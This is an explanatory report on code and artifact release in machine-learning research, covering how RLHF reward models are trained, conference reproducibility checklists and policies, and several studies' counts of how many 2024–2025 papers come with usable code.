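# Code release for machine-learning papers and the reproducibility of reward-model methods

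## What a paper can release, and how reward models are trained

Code release means publishing the software that produced a research paper's results along with the paper itself. It matters a great deal in machine learning because the experiment is a program. Researchers write code that trains a model on data, run it, and report how well the model does. The paper describes that program in nine or ten pages of prose and equations, and leaves out many choices made in the code, such as how to pad short inputs or what numbers to start the training from. These choices are called implementation details, and some of them can change the result.

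An outsider who wants to check a paper depends on what its authors publish besides the text, and when. This is especially true of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train language models on human preferences. An RLHF result comes from several training runs in sequence, each with its own data and settings, and a gap in any one of them affects everything after it.

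### Artifacts and what they allow

The things that come with a paper are usually called "artifacts". The Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines an artifact as any digital object that the authors made for the study or that the experiment generated, including software, scripts, input data and raw results. Machine learning adds another important item, the weights. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and for practical purposes they are the trained model.

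*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026), which argues for stronger checks during peer review, describes three common situations: authors release no code, the weights with inference code, or both training and inference code. Inference code runs a finished model on new inputs. With this code and the weights, a reader can try new examples, recompute the benchmark scores and look for failures, but can't find out how the model was produced. If the authors had trained on the test questions by mistake, the weights would look like those of a very good model.

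Readers need both the training code and the training data to repeat the training. If a paper releases only the code, they can still read the method and apply it to other data, but they have to write the code again if it releases only the data.

Smaller artifacts matter too. Evaluation code turns a model's outputs into the score in the paper, configuration files record a run's settings, and logs record its progress, such as how the error fell over time. Hicsonmez and colleagues want reviewers to look at logs because publishing them raises few legal or privacy problems, though they concede that a log can't rule out leaked test data. A reproducibility checklist (a form in which authors state what their paper documents and releases) on McGill University's site lists five items for shared code: the software it depends on, training code, evaluation code, trained models, and a README with the exact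 command for each result.

Under *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a model can qualify as an "Open Model" while its training code and data both stay private. The framework sorts 17 components into three classes. The lowest class, "Open Model", includes the final weights. The middle class adds training code, and the top class, "Open Science", adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and the intermediate checkpoints (weights saved partway through training). An open recipe is a release of data, code, settings and weights together, meant to let others repeat the whole training.

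*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a benchmark for AI agents that reproduce papers. Of its 1,029 tasks, 398 require only an evaluation and 631 require the full procedure. An agent can complete an evaluation task by scoring the authors' checkpoint, but that doesn't count as having done the training.

### Re-runs and reimplementations

Researchers can check a computational result with either a re-run, which uses the authors' code and data, or a reimplementation, which uses new code written from the paper's description.

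A successful re-run shows that the released code produces the published numbers, but not that the code is correct, because any bug in it runs again too. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, list this among the common objections to code-submission policies. They answer that reimplementing from the description is valuable, but that having the code makes both checking and reimplementing much easier.

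In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff argued that a scientifically complete paper should be reproducible without its authors' code, and he refused to look at that code while writing his own. But a failed reimplementation could mean that the idea doesn't work, the paper left out a detail, or the new code has a bug, and the result alone doesn't show which.

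Neither route should give exactly the published number. Wang and colleagues write the measurement from a reproduction attempt as

Y = μ + D + ε

where μ is the average score that the experiment, faithfully executed, would give over many runs. D is the shift that comes from doing something different from what the paper specifies, and ε is random variation. Much of ε comes from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and a different seed gives a somewhat different score. Averaging over more runs shrinks the uncertainty that ε causes. It does nothing about D, and unreported implementation details end up in D. Note also that the published score is itself one draw, and not μ.

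Papers use "replicated" and "reproduced" inconsistently. Until 2020, ACM's "Results Replicated" badge meant that another team had obtained the result using the authors' artifacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant that the team had done so without them. ACM then swapped the two terms to match other sciences, as its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A 2018 paper and a 2022 paper can therefore both follow ACM and use the same word with opposite meanings. ACM's archived page for the old badges contains both senses, the new one in its definitions of terms and the old one in its descriptions of badges. According to *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), ACM had based the original pair on a vocabulary for physical measurement that doesn't define "replicability".

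Other authors define the terms differently. Pineau and colleagues call a result "robust" if it holds with new code on the same data, and "replicable" if it holds on new data. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues call *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* a replication study, but count the papers they "reproduced", some with the original code and some with their own. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) found eight distinct topics under that label, including the choice between competing models and the quality of data labels. "Reproducibility" works best as an umbrella term, with "re-run" for running the original code and "reimplementation" for writing new code.

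### From preprint to conference

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences such as NeurIPS, one of the largest, and many papers are public months before the conference meets.

A paper's first public version is often a preprint, which authors post online without waiting for reviewers. NeurIPS (2026), in its handbook for authors and reviewers, permits preprints that carry the authors' names. The official code, meaning code from the paper's own authors, can appear the same day. The preprint may instead contain a promise of code or a link to a placeholder repository, which is a public code page with nothing usable on it, often just a note that code is coming.

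NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set May 6 as the deadline for the full paper and all supplementary material. Review is double-blind, so authors and reviewers don't learn each other's names. Authors may upload their code as a ZIP file of up to 100 MB, but they have to remove anything that identifies them. Reviewers have to keep the code confidential, so only a handful of people see it at this stage.

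Authors received their reviews on July 22 and could discuss them with reviewers from July 27 to August 3, according to NeurIPS's list of dates. They may not upload a revised paper or new supplementary files in that period, and their replies may not contain links. The only exception is that if reviewers ask for code, authors can send an anonymized link to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews. Authors can also use their replies to promise to release code later, since that doesn't require a link.

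NeurIPS sent out decisions on September 24, and the conference runs from December 6 to 13 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. After acceptance, authors prepare the camera-ready version, the final text for publication, and NeurIPS asks them to provide non-anonymous links. This is the natural time to make code public, though conferences differ in how firmly they insist on it. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that nobody currently checks whether a link added after acceptance leads to sensible code.

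Release lag is the time between a paper's first public version and usable official code. If a group posts its preprint on the day of the submission deadline and opens its repository on the first day of the conference, the lag is seven months, even though the group has missed no date in the conference calendar. The lag can also start without a preprint. Submissions to ICLR, another large conference, are public during review, as Pineau and colleagues note, so anyone can start on a reimplementation before the authors know whether the paper has been accepted.

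### How RLHF works

RLHF is useful when people can recognize a good answer but nobody can write a formula for one. A good summary, for example, is hard to define, but most readers can say which of two summaries they prefer. The method turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains a language model to score well.

Researchers begin with a pretrained language model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They usually fine-tune it on examples of the behavior they want, such as questions with good answers. The result is the starting point for the policy, the model that RLHF trains. They also keep a frozen copy of this starting model as a reference.

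Preference data consists of two or more model outputs for the same prompt and a label showing which one a judge, either a person or another model, preferred. The datasets can be small. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a study of the code OpenAI released for its 2019 RLHF work, describes tasks in which the model continued a 64-token passage with 24 tokens of its own. OpenAI had only about 5,000 labels for the descriptive writing task.

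**The reward model.** This is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an output y. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives the preferred output 2.0 and the other one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. The reward model therefore puts a probability of about 82% on the choice the judge made. If the scores were swapped, that probability would be about 18% and the loss about 1.70.

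The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged, and preference data cannot determine the zero point. To set one, OpenAI's code computed the mean and standard deviation of the rewards on sample outputs, then shifted and scaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. Hugging Face found that the code did this both before and after reward-model training.

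**Policy training.** Now the policy writes outputs to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Early RLHF work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update. The cycle then repeats with new outputs. The quantity to maximize is

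E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own outputs. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference model to write a certain output, the log ratio for that output is log 4, or about 1.39. At β = 0.1, this subtracts about 0.14 from the reward.

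The objective includes the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to a limited set of outputs. A policy that drifts far from those outputs may produce text that scores very well but reads terribly. The strength of the penalty depends on both β and the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the objective's optimum as halving β. A paper that reports β without saying how it scaled the reward therefore doesn't give readers enough information to reproduce the penalty's effect.

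**Evaluation.** Finally, researchers test the trained policy on prompts they held back from training, and people or another model compare its answers with those of a baseline.

Repeating the whole chain takes quite a collection of artifacts:

| Step | What a full repetition needs |
|---|---|
| Supervised start | Pretrained model, example prompts and answers, fine-tuning code and settings |
| Preference data | Prompts, the outputs that the judges saw, preference labels, instructions to the judges |
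| Reward model | Training code and settings, plus the finished weights for comparison |
| Policy training | Training prompts, reward-model weights, reference model, policy code, β and other settings, seeds |
| Evaluation | Evaluation prompts, sampling settings, the judge and its instructions |

A "seeds" entry may need more detail than a single number. OpenAI's code ran on eight processors in parallel and gave each its own seed by adding a multiple of 100,003 to a base number. Someone who knows only the base number can't recreate the same random choices.

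The entries also differ in how well a reader can replace them when they are missing. A competent programmer can rewrite missing policy code and try several values for a missing β. Missing preference labels are harder to replace, because new judges would disagree with the old ones on some pairs, and without the original outputs they wouldn't even be judging the same pairs. If the reward-model weights are published, a reader can train a new policy against the same reward without the labels, but still needs the labels to check whether that reward reflects what the judges preferred.

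## What conferences and journals require

Most large machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release code but do not require it. They usually require a reproducibility checklist. A few other venues require the code itself or appoint specialist reviewers to examine it.

### NeurIPS and its checklist

NeurIPS (2026) requires a completed checklist in every submission and rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. The paper template contains the questions. Authors answer each one "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify the answer in one or two sentences. Reviewers see the answers and treat them as one factor in their evaluation, and the final checklist is published with the paper.

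NeurIPS asks authors whether their paper discloses everything readers need to reproduce its main results, with or without code. It warns that answering "no" will make a poor impression, because every submission must provide some reasonable way to reproduce its results. For a new algorithm, a clear description is enough. For a new language model, authors can give other researchers access to the model or explain how to rebuild it.

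Another question on the NeurIPS form is whether the paper gives open access to its code and data, with the exact commands to run. "No" is an acceptable answer, and reviewers can't reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. An RLHF group could therefore fill in the form honestly, keep its code and preference data private, and still publish a new training algorithm at NeurIPS.

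Uploading code for review is also optional, though NeurIPS "strongly" encourages it when a main contribution depends on an experiment. The code should include training and evaluation scripts and ideally run as is. If it doesn't, authors have to explain why, for example because it needs unusual hardware. Reviewers don't have to open it. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code again after acceptance, but its instructions on code and final versions list no penalty for authors who promise code and never deliver it. The policy has changed little in six years. NeurIPS (2020) expected code for accepted papers by the camera-ready deadline but said explicitly that it wasn't required.

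NeurIPS is stricter in its Evaluations & Datasets track, where the dataset or benchmark is often the contribution. NeurIPS (2026) made datasets and code for this track due on the same day as the paper.

### ICML, ICLR, AAAI and AISTATS

Under ICML's 2026 instructions, reproducibility and easy availability of code count in the decision on a paper, but reviewers can choose whether to look at the supplementary files, which contain the code. Code can therefore help a paper even if nobody has opened it.

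ICML does have one rule that matters for code release. When it accepts a paper, it publishes the originally submitted manuscript and supplementary files on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews, so readers get any code the authors uploaded in January. In 2019, only the reviewers and chairs in charge of a paper could see its code, according to the *FAQ on ICML 2019 Code Submission Policy*. The current rule may also discourage hesitant authors from uploading anything. Authors who cite code in the final version must supply an archival link, but the instructions include no penalty if the link leads to an empty page.

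ICLR has invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement since 2022. It also encourages them to submit code, but reviewers may ignore it. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) compared the guidance at five conferences and found that ICLR's covers only code and datasets. AAAI, a general AI conference, introduced a checklist in 2021 that also covers pseudocode, hardware, software versions and experimental settings, but not how the data is split between training and testing.

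The requirements of AISTATS 2026, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, were typical. Authors had to upload the accepted paper and a signed copyright form, and a paper that missed the deadline would not appear in the proceedings. A link to a code repository was optional.

Hicsonmez and colleagues observe that reviewers sometimes look favorably on a promise to release code. When they served as area chairs, several reviewers of the papers they handled asked about release plans. Once the conference has accepted a paper, it can do little to make the authors keep that promise.

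### Venues that require code or reward it

Hicsonmez and colleagues report that VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. ASIACCS, a computer-security conference, also requires this, but in 2026 it had no process for evaluating the code and let authors withhold it if they gave a valid reason.

ICPR, a pattern-recognition conference, has offered a badge for reproducible research since 2016. A separate group of reviewers examines the code using its own criteria, and the reproducibility chairs add an overall assessment. They review only papers the conference has already accepted, so a paper with missing or broken code stays in the program but doesn't receive the badge.

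The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) has a checklist and a structured abstract, and it awards badges to papers that make their data or code available or that others have independently reproduced. It also publishes reports in which researchers implement and validate an earlier JAIR paper.

A requirement at submission applies when authors have the most to lose. Badge committees meet after papers are accepted, so a badge works only if authors want it enough to prepare their code.

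### The 2019 program and the reproducibility challenge

The checklists at these conferences go back to NeurIPS 2019, where authors filled one in when they submitted their papers. In a later report on the program, which Coakley and colleagues cite, Pineau and colleagues wrote that authors classed 9% of submissions as mainly theoretical. Questions about experiments therefore applied to most of the rest.

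The program also included a reproducibility challenge, in which outside researchers tested the claims of accepted papers. Hicsonmez and colleagues count 173 papers submitted to the challenge, compared with 1,427 papers accepted at the conference. The following year NeurIPS added a checklist for the code itself. The checklist came from Papers with Code, a website that links papers to their repositories (Facebook AI, *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates*, 2020).

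Joelle Pineau started the reproducibility challenge at ICLR in 2018, and it has since grown into a regular venue. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes the early editions as an exercise in which people picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Instructors at the University of Amsterdam built a course around the challenge. This work earns little credit in a field that rewards new methods, so the organizers looked for better places to publish it. In 2023 they moved publication to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open peer review.

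In 2026 the challenge became an official NeurIPS track. TMLR must accept a study before it is eligible, and careful failures to reproduce are as welcome as confirmations. Even this track does not require authors to release code, though NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) "strongly" recommends that they share it and place it in a permanent archive.

### Did checklists change what authors do?

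Coakley and colleagues looked for an effect of checklists and guidelines in 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI (another general AI conference) and NeurIPS. They used a language model to record which of seven kinds of information each paper contained. After leaving out the theoretical papers, they fitted two straight lines to each conference's yearly percentages, one for the years before its checklist or guideline and one for the years after. They expected the second line to be steeper if the checklist or guideline had an effect.

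The results for NeurIPS, in percentage points per year, were as follows:

| What the paper reports | 2014–2018 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.81 | 11.74 |
| Experimental settings | −0.80 | 3.06 |
| Dataset splits | 0.28 | 2.10 |
| Software versions | 0.00 | 1.64 |
| Pseudocode | −0.94 | 0.59 |
| Open datasets | 2.77 | 1.60 |
| Open code | 5.04 | 4.91 |

Open code was already spreading quickly and continued at almost exactly the same pace, while hardware reporting began to rise rapidly. The four kinds of information that sped up most need only a few lines of text, which an author can add on the day of the deadline, whereas releasing code takes much more work. A paper counts as having open code here if it mentions a link to code. The language model didn't follow the links, so a link to a placeholder repository also counts.

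Five conferences and seven kinds of information give 35 comparisons, and the later line was steeper in 15 of them. If each slope were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of at least 15 rises would be about 84%. Coakley and colleagues find no statistical evidence that checklists sped up the improvement in documentation.

That test counts the direction of each change and ignores its size, so the very large change in hardware reporting at NeurIPS counts as much as the change in open datasets at ICML, from 1.35 points a year to 1.62. Some of the lines also rest on very little data. ICML's later period covers only 2023 and 2024, so its slope is just the difference between two years. The test would also miss a sudden jump. If many authors had started reporting something in 2019 and the share had then stayed level, the jump would fall between the earlier and later lines, and neither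 would be steep.

The hardware figure is much harder to dismiss as noise, but it doesn't prove that the checklist caused the change. Proving that would require knowing what NeurIPS papers would have looked like without the checklist. Something else that changed around 2019 could have altered the trend at the same time.

Pseudocode wasn't on the 2019 NeurIPS checklist, yet its slope rose by 1.53 points a year, nearly as much as the slope for software versions, which were on it. Across all five conferences, the slope rose for 12 of the 26 items that the forms covered and for 3 of the 9 that they didn't. The difference favors the covered items, but the comparison group of nine is too small for the difference to mean much.

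Using another conference as the control group wouldn't solve this. Authors choose where to submit, and Coakley and colleagues say they couldn't control for that choice. If groups that can't share code avoid a conference with a demanding checklist, the proportion of papers with code there goes up even if nobody changes their habits. Also, someone who learned to report hardware for NeurIPS will probably do it for ICML too, which would make the NeurIPS checklist look less effective than it was.

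Growth in the use of open datasets also had to slow, regardless of any effect from the checklists, because the share of papers using them can't exceed 100%. By 2024, 91% of empirical papers at the five conferences used open datasets. At the pre-2019 growth rate of 3.48 points a year, the share would gain the remaining nine points in under three years. Hardware reporting at NeurIPS had plenty of room to grow, since it rose by 11.74 points a year from 2019 to 2024, or almost 59 points in total.

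The checklist may also have affected the measurement directly. In data that Hicsonmez and colleagues collected, the number of NeurIPS papers with no web address anywhere in the PDF fell from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, probably because the 2024 files included the checklist, whose printed guidelines contain web addresses. If so, a language model reading those files would have read the authors' checklist answers as part of the paper. This could have raised the counts for the last year of the series, but not for earlier years.

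A randomized trial would measure the checklist's effect much better. NeurIPS, which already runs randomized experiments on its review process, could give the checklist to a random half of its submissions and compare the papers afterwards. For now, it's plausible that the checklist got authors to add a line about their hardware, but there is little sign that it got them to release code.

### A proposal to check evidence instead of code

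Hicsonmez and colleagues assume that the big conferences won't make code compulsory, and propose that reviewers check training logs instead. Authors would submit logs for the experiments behind their main claims. They would label each log with the result it supports and record the dataset size, model size, computing power used, training settings and how the loss changed during training.

A reviewer could then look for contradictions. Suppose a paper reports training on 10,000 examples, in batches of 100, for 20 passes through the data. Each pass takes 100 steps, so the log should show 2,000 steps. If it shows 4,000 steps for the same 20 passes, the authors probably used twice as much data as they reported.

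Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors also submit the model's outputs, the correct answers and the evaluation code, packaged to run in a web browser. One reviewer per paper would run the evaluation and compare the scores with those in the paper. This works for metrics with a mathematical definition. The proposal leaves out studies with human participants, so it would exclude the human comparisons that many RLHF papers rely on. A reviewer could recount the recorded votes but couldn't repeat the comparisons that produced them.

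The remaining check is meant to catch placeholder repositories. Authors who want to list a code link would submit it by the camera-ready deadline, and a reviewer would confirm before the conference opens that the repository contains the expected software. A program could do most of this checking. The proceedings website would show only confirmed links. A partial release could still pass, because nobody would check that the code was complete.

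The conference would publish ratings for the logs and metrics next to each paper. Authors could decline to provide them if they gave a reason, such as private data or a purely theoretical paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues suggest starting with logs and adding the metric check once reviewers are used to reading logs. They accept that a dishonest group could forge both, but they expect the checks to catch careless mistakes and to make fraud harder to excuse as an oversight.

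Reviewers already have more to read than they can manage, and they rarely look at submitted code. Hicsonmez and colleagues handled 74 submissions as area chairs at recent computer-vision conferences, and 16 came with code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those papers mentioned the code, both just to say that the reviewer appreciated the effort.

Hicsonmez and colleagues tested the burden of their proposal on five experienced reviewers. Checking a short evaluation script took about 5 minutes, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. These times are encouraging, but the team had prepared both scripts themselves, and material from hurried authors would be messier. At an hour each, checking the 5,290 main-track papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would take more than 5,000 hours, and reviewers would also have to check the rejected submissions.

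The confidentiality rule at NeurIPS also bars reviewers from sharing submissions with language models that the conference hasn't approved, and ICML forbids reviewers to use code from submissions. Hicsonmez and colleagues think such rules protect authors enough for them to hand over evaluation code and copyrighted data. But they also want the conference to publish the logs and results of accepted papers. Those logs would include the model's size, its training settings and an estimate of the computing power it needed, which a company that keeps its training code secret may well want to keep secret too. A secure outside server could run private code without showing it to reviewers, but Hicsonmez and colleagues consider this too expensive to be likely soon.

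Hicsonmez and colleagues summarize a 2018 paper by Chris Drummond as arguing that reproducibility isn't essential to science, that requiring code is unnecessary and would reduce paper acceptance to a matter of narrow technical criteria, and that misconduct does little harm in practice.

They disagree with him about the harm. An excellent score that nobody can reproduce can keep honest work out of a conference, because reviewers expect new methods to beat it. His worry about narrow criteria is harder to answer. The proposal doesn't require code, but its ratings for logs and metrics would affect whether a paper is accepted. The worry applies much less to the link check, which happens after acceptance and only establishes whether the authors have released the code they promised.

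## How many papers come with code

Three research teams have counted how many machine-learning conference papers from 2024 come with code. The first looked for a link in the abstract and found one in 19.5% of papers. The second downloaded the repositories, checked their contents, and found code for about half of papers. The third looked for a statement in the paper that code is available and found one in 69%. The second figure is the best estimate of how many papers have a public repository containing at least some of their code.

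### Three counts for 2024

The lowest figure comes from *Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They were building a system that writes code from the text of a paper, and wanted to show how often researchers would need it. They searched the preprint abstracts of accepted papers for an address on GitHub, the website where most researchers keep their public code, and found one for 21.2% of papers at ICLR, 16.7% at ICML and 20.6% at NeurIPS. This takes only a simple text search, and they report no check by hand.

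The search of abstracts misses a lot of code because many authors put the link in a footnote or at the end of the introduction, and others link to a project page that leads to the repository. It can also overcount, since an abstract may link to an empty repository.

Hicsonmez and colleagues searched the full text of 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025, from the same three conferences and from CVPR and ICCV, two large computer-vision conferences. A program extracted every web address, and a small language model (InternLM3, with 8 billion parameters) picked the one most likely to lead to the paper's own code. The program then tried to download the repository. If the address led to a project page, it looked for a repository link there. Finally, the language model checked whether the downloaded files included training code, test code (for running or evaluating the finished model) and weights.

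By this method, 49.1% of the papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 (4,405 of 8,967) had training or test code. *Paper2Code* reported 19.5% for the same conferences and year, so nearly all of the gap must come from where the two teams looked for code.

Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted the prompts until the model's answers matched a human analysis of 100 random papers, so agreement on those papers is little evidence of accuracy on the other 55,000. They believe the remaining errors are small and tend to overstate how many papers have code. The prompt also accepted explicit training instructions as evidence of training code, and nobody tried to run the code.

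Coakley and colleagues, whose study also tested the effect of checklists, asked a larger language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each paper's text alone whether it provides access to the source code. Among empirical papers at the five conferences they studied, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

They developed the prompts on one set of 400 labelled papers and tested them on 160 others, which is a much better design. The model found 72 of the 74 papers that had open code (97.3%). It also wrongly marked 9 papers as having code, so 88.9% of the papers it marked had code.

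| Count | Conferences in 2024 | What qualifies as code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | A GitHub address in the preprint abstract | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | CVPR, ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | A repository that downloads and contains training or test code | 48.4% |
| Coakley and colleagues | AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS | A link, a release statement or a mention of supplementary code | 69% of empirical papers |

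### Whether a promise counts as code

Coakley and colleagues don't count a promise of future release as open code. They prompt the model to answer "no" if a paper's authors write that code "will be made available", offer it on request, or link only to a project page.

But the model accepts a claim of code release if it is in the present tense. "We release our code" is enough for a "yes", even without a link, and so is a statement that the code is in the supplementary material. A paper with a placeholder repository therefore counts if the authors describe the code as released, but not if they write "code coming soon".

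The published examples of the model's mistakes show that it can be unclear whether a paper comes with code. One NeurIPS 2022 paper on reinforcement learning has the answer "[Yes]" to a checklist question about including code. The model accepted that as evidence, but the human annotator did not. Checklist answers can therefore inflate the count for years before 2024 too. An AAAI 2021 paper says that its source code is in the supplementary material. The model again answered "yes" and the annotator "no", although the prompt explicitly allows supplementary code.

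### Why 69% and "about half" can both be right

The model's known errors explain very little of the difference. In the 160-paper test it missed 2 of 74 papers with code and wrongly marked 9 of 86 papers without it. If p is the true share and the same error rates held in 2024, then

0.69 = 0.973p + 0.105(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.67. Leaving out theory explains a bit more. In 2024, 94% of the papers were empirical, so if no theoretical paper had code, 69% of empirical papers would be about 65% of all papers.

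Most of the remaining difference is probably between what authors state and what their repositories contain. Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded a repository for 62% of the 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which is close to 65%. The figure drops to 49% only when the repository must contain training or test code.

The repository count missed some real code, which explains part of the difference. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched PDFs, so they would not have found code that authors uploaded only as a ZIP file with their submission. ICML publishes those files, and Coakley and colleagues accept a statement that the files contain code. The true share of papers with some public code could therefore be a little above half.

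For a fourth count, in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) collected the GitHub links in accepted papers and kept those that led to a live repository in 2025. For the 2024 conferences, they found 1,008 repositories at ICML, 898 at ICLR and 1,568 at NeurIPS, or 39 to 40 per 100 papers at each conference. These figures count repositories rather than papers, and some of the repositories could belong to other people, since authors also link to tools they used.

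That should make the count too high, but it is well below the 1,464 repositories that Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded for ICLR 2024. The most likely explanation is that the two programs differ in how many links they extract from a PDF.

Many older counts relied on Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their repositories, because researchers could count the links without opening any PDFs. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025, and Hugging Face launched a page of trending papers as a successor. Researchers who want comparable figures for later years have to find the repositories themselves.

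### From accepted paper to trained weights

The figures for ICLR 2025 show where papers drop out of the repository count:

| Stage | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 3,827 | 100% |
| PDF downloaded | 3,708 | 96.9% |
| Language model picked out a code link | 3,272 | 85.5% |
| Repository downloaded | 2,518 | 65.8% |
| Training or test code found | 1,964 | 51.3% |
| Weights found | 837 | 21.9% |

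Broken links cause the biggest loss. The program failed to download a repository for 754 of the 3,272 papers with a suspected code link. Sometimes the language model had picked the wrong address, such as a link to somebody else's tool, but Hicsonmez and colleagues report that in most cases the authors' link was unreachable.

Another 554 repositories could be downloaded but contained neither training nor test code. Some were placeholders with only a short README. Hicsonmez and colleagues don't report how many, and others may have been datasets or wrong links. Even if all 554 were placeholders, they would make up 14.5% of the accepted papers.

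Of the 1,964 papers with code, 1,728 had training code and 1,834 had test code, so 1,598, or about 42% of ICLR papers, must have had both. Another 236 had only test code, and 130 had only training code.

Far fewer papers release model weights than code. A reader of an RLHF paper might therefore get the script for training the reward model but not the trained model, and have to pay for the training before checking anything else.

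Code that is available may still be hard to install. Wolter and Veeramacheneni checked the ICML 2024 repositories for standard files and found a README in 95% but a license in only about half. If a repository has no license, GitHub's terms let the public do little more than view the code and copy it within the site. Only 39.2% had either of the two usual files listing the software that the code depends on. Authors can put this information elsewhere, so the figure somewhat understates how many repositories provide it, but each file takes a single command to create.

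### Did code sharing fall in 2025?

Hicsonmez and colleagues report that the share of papers with training or test code fell markedly at all five conferences in 2025, but the counts in their appendix don't fully support this. The shares below are those counts divided by the number of accepted papers. They compare 2025 with 2024, or with 2023 for ICCV, which meets every second year.

| Conference | Training code, earlier year | Training code, 2025 | Training or test code, earlier year | Training or test code, 2025 |
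|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 43.2% | 38.7% | 46.2% | 44.1% |
| ICCV | 46.0% | 35.0% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| ICLR | 48.6% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 51.3% |
| ICML | 40.2% | 39.4% | 43.7% | 44.5% |
| NeurIPS | 47.1% | 36.4% | 50.9% | 49.3% |

The share of papers with training code fell at every conference, though by less than one point at ICML. But the claim is about training or test code, and the share of papers with either rose slightly at ICML and fell by 0.9 points at ICLR. The ICLR drop disappears if the 119 papers whose PDFs the program never obtained are left out, which makes the share 53.0% in both years.

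A different problem with the NeurIPS figures is that unusually few papers appear to have both training and test code. The appendix lists 1,927 papers with training code, 2,079 with test code and 2,608 with at least one of them. If all three counts are right, 1,398 papers have both, which is 54% of the papers with any code. That share was between 81% and 85% at the other four conferences in 2025, and 85% at NeurIPS in 2024.

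An error in the table seems more likely than hundreds of NeurIPS authors suddenly releasing one half of their code without the other. If the total were 2,208 instead of 2,608, a difference of one digit, the overlap would be 81%, in line with the other figures. The share of NeurIPS papers with code would then be 41.7%, a drop of nine points from 2024. The mistake could also be in one of the other two numbers. Either way, the 49.3% shouldn't be relied on much, and the decline at NeurIPS may well be larger than the one in the appendix.

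Some of the decline may disappear with time, because researchers have had the least time to publish code for the newest papers. The drops in training code were largest at ICCV and NeurIPS, the last two of these conferences to meet in 2025.

The number of papers with code is still growing. ICLR accepted two thirds more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and the number with training or test code rose from 1,199 to 1,964. The share of ICLR papers with code stopped growing before 2025. It was 52.2% in 2022, 52.0% in 2023 and 52.2% in 2024.

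Coakley and colleagues also find a plateau at ICLR, where their trend line for open code is exactly flat from 2022 to 2024. At ICML they find a rise of 1.4 points between 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.9 points in the repository count. The two teams differ widely on how many papers have code but agree fairly well on the direction, which makes the ICLR plateau more believable than either study would alone.

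Growth in code release has stalled at ICLR and slowed at ICML, and papers at the vision conferences came with noticeably less training code in 2025. Code release at NeurIPS was still increasing up to 2024, but the 2025 figure is too doubtful to show whether that continued. The evidence therefore doesn't show a general collapse across conferences.

In the appendix, Hicsonmez and colleagues also count repositories with open complaints about installing the code or reproducing the results. They give the share as 1.9% of papers with code in 2023, 2.3% in 2024 and 4.0% in 2025. Their tables match the first two figures but give 5.8% for 2025. CVPR and ICCV account for 359 of the 489 complaints that year. A low share isn't very reassuring, because a repository that nobody has tried to use has no complaints, and owners can close complaints without fixing anything.

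### Language models, reinforcement learning and RLHF

The decline isn't due to a surge of theoretical papers that don't need code. Hicsonmez and colleagues had the language model assign each paper to one of ten topics based on its first two pages. The share of theoretical papers was falling, and code had generally become more common among them or stayed level.

The ten topics include language models and foundation models, reinforcement learning and decision making, and trustworthy, fair and robust machine learning. Hicsonmez and colleagues chart the share of papers with code in each topic and report that it fell in all but a few. The appendix tables list counts by conference and not by topic, so a reader can't repeat the check that found the problems above. Small differences between topics, such as between language models and reinforcement learning, may therefore be unreliable.

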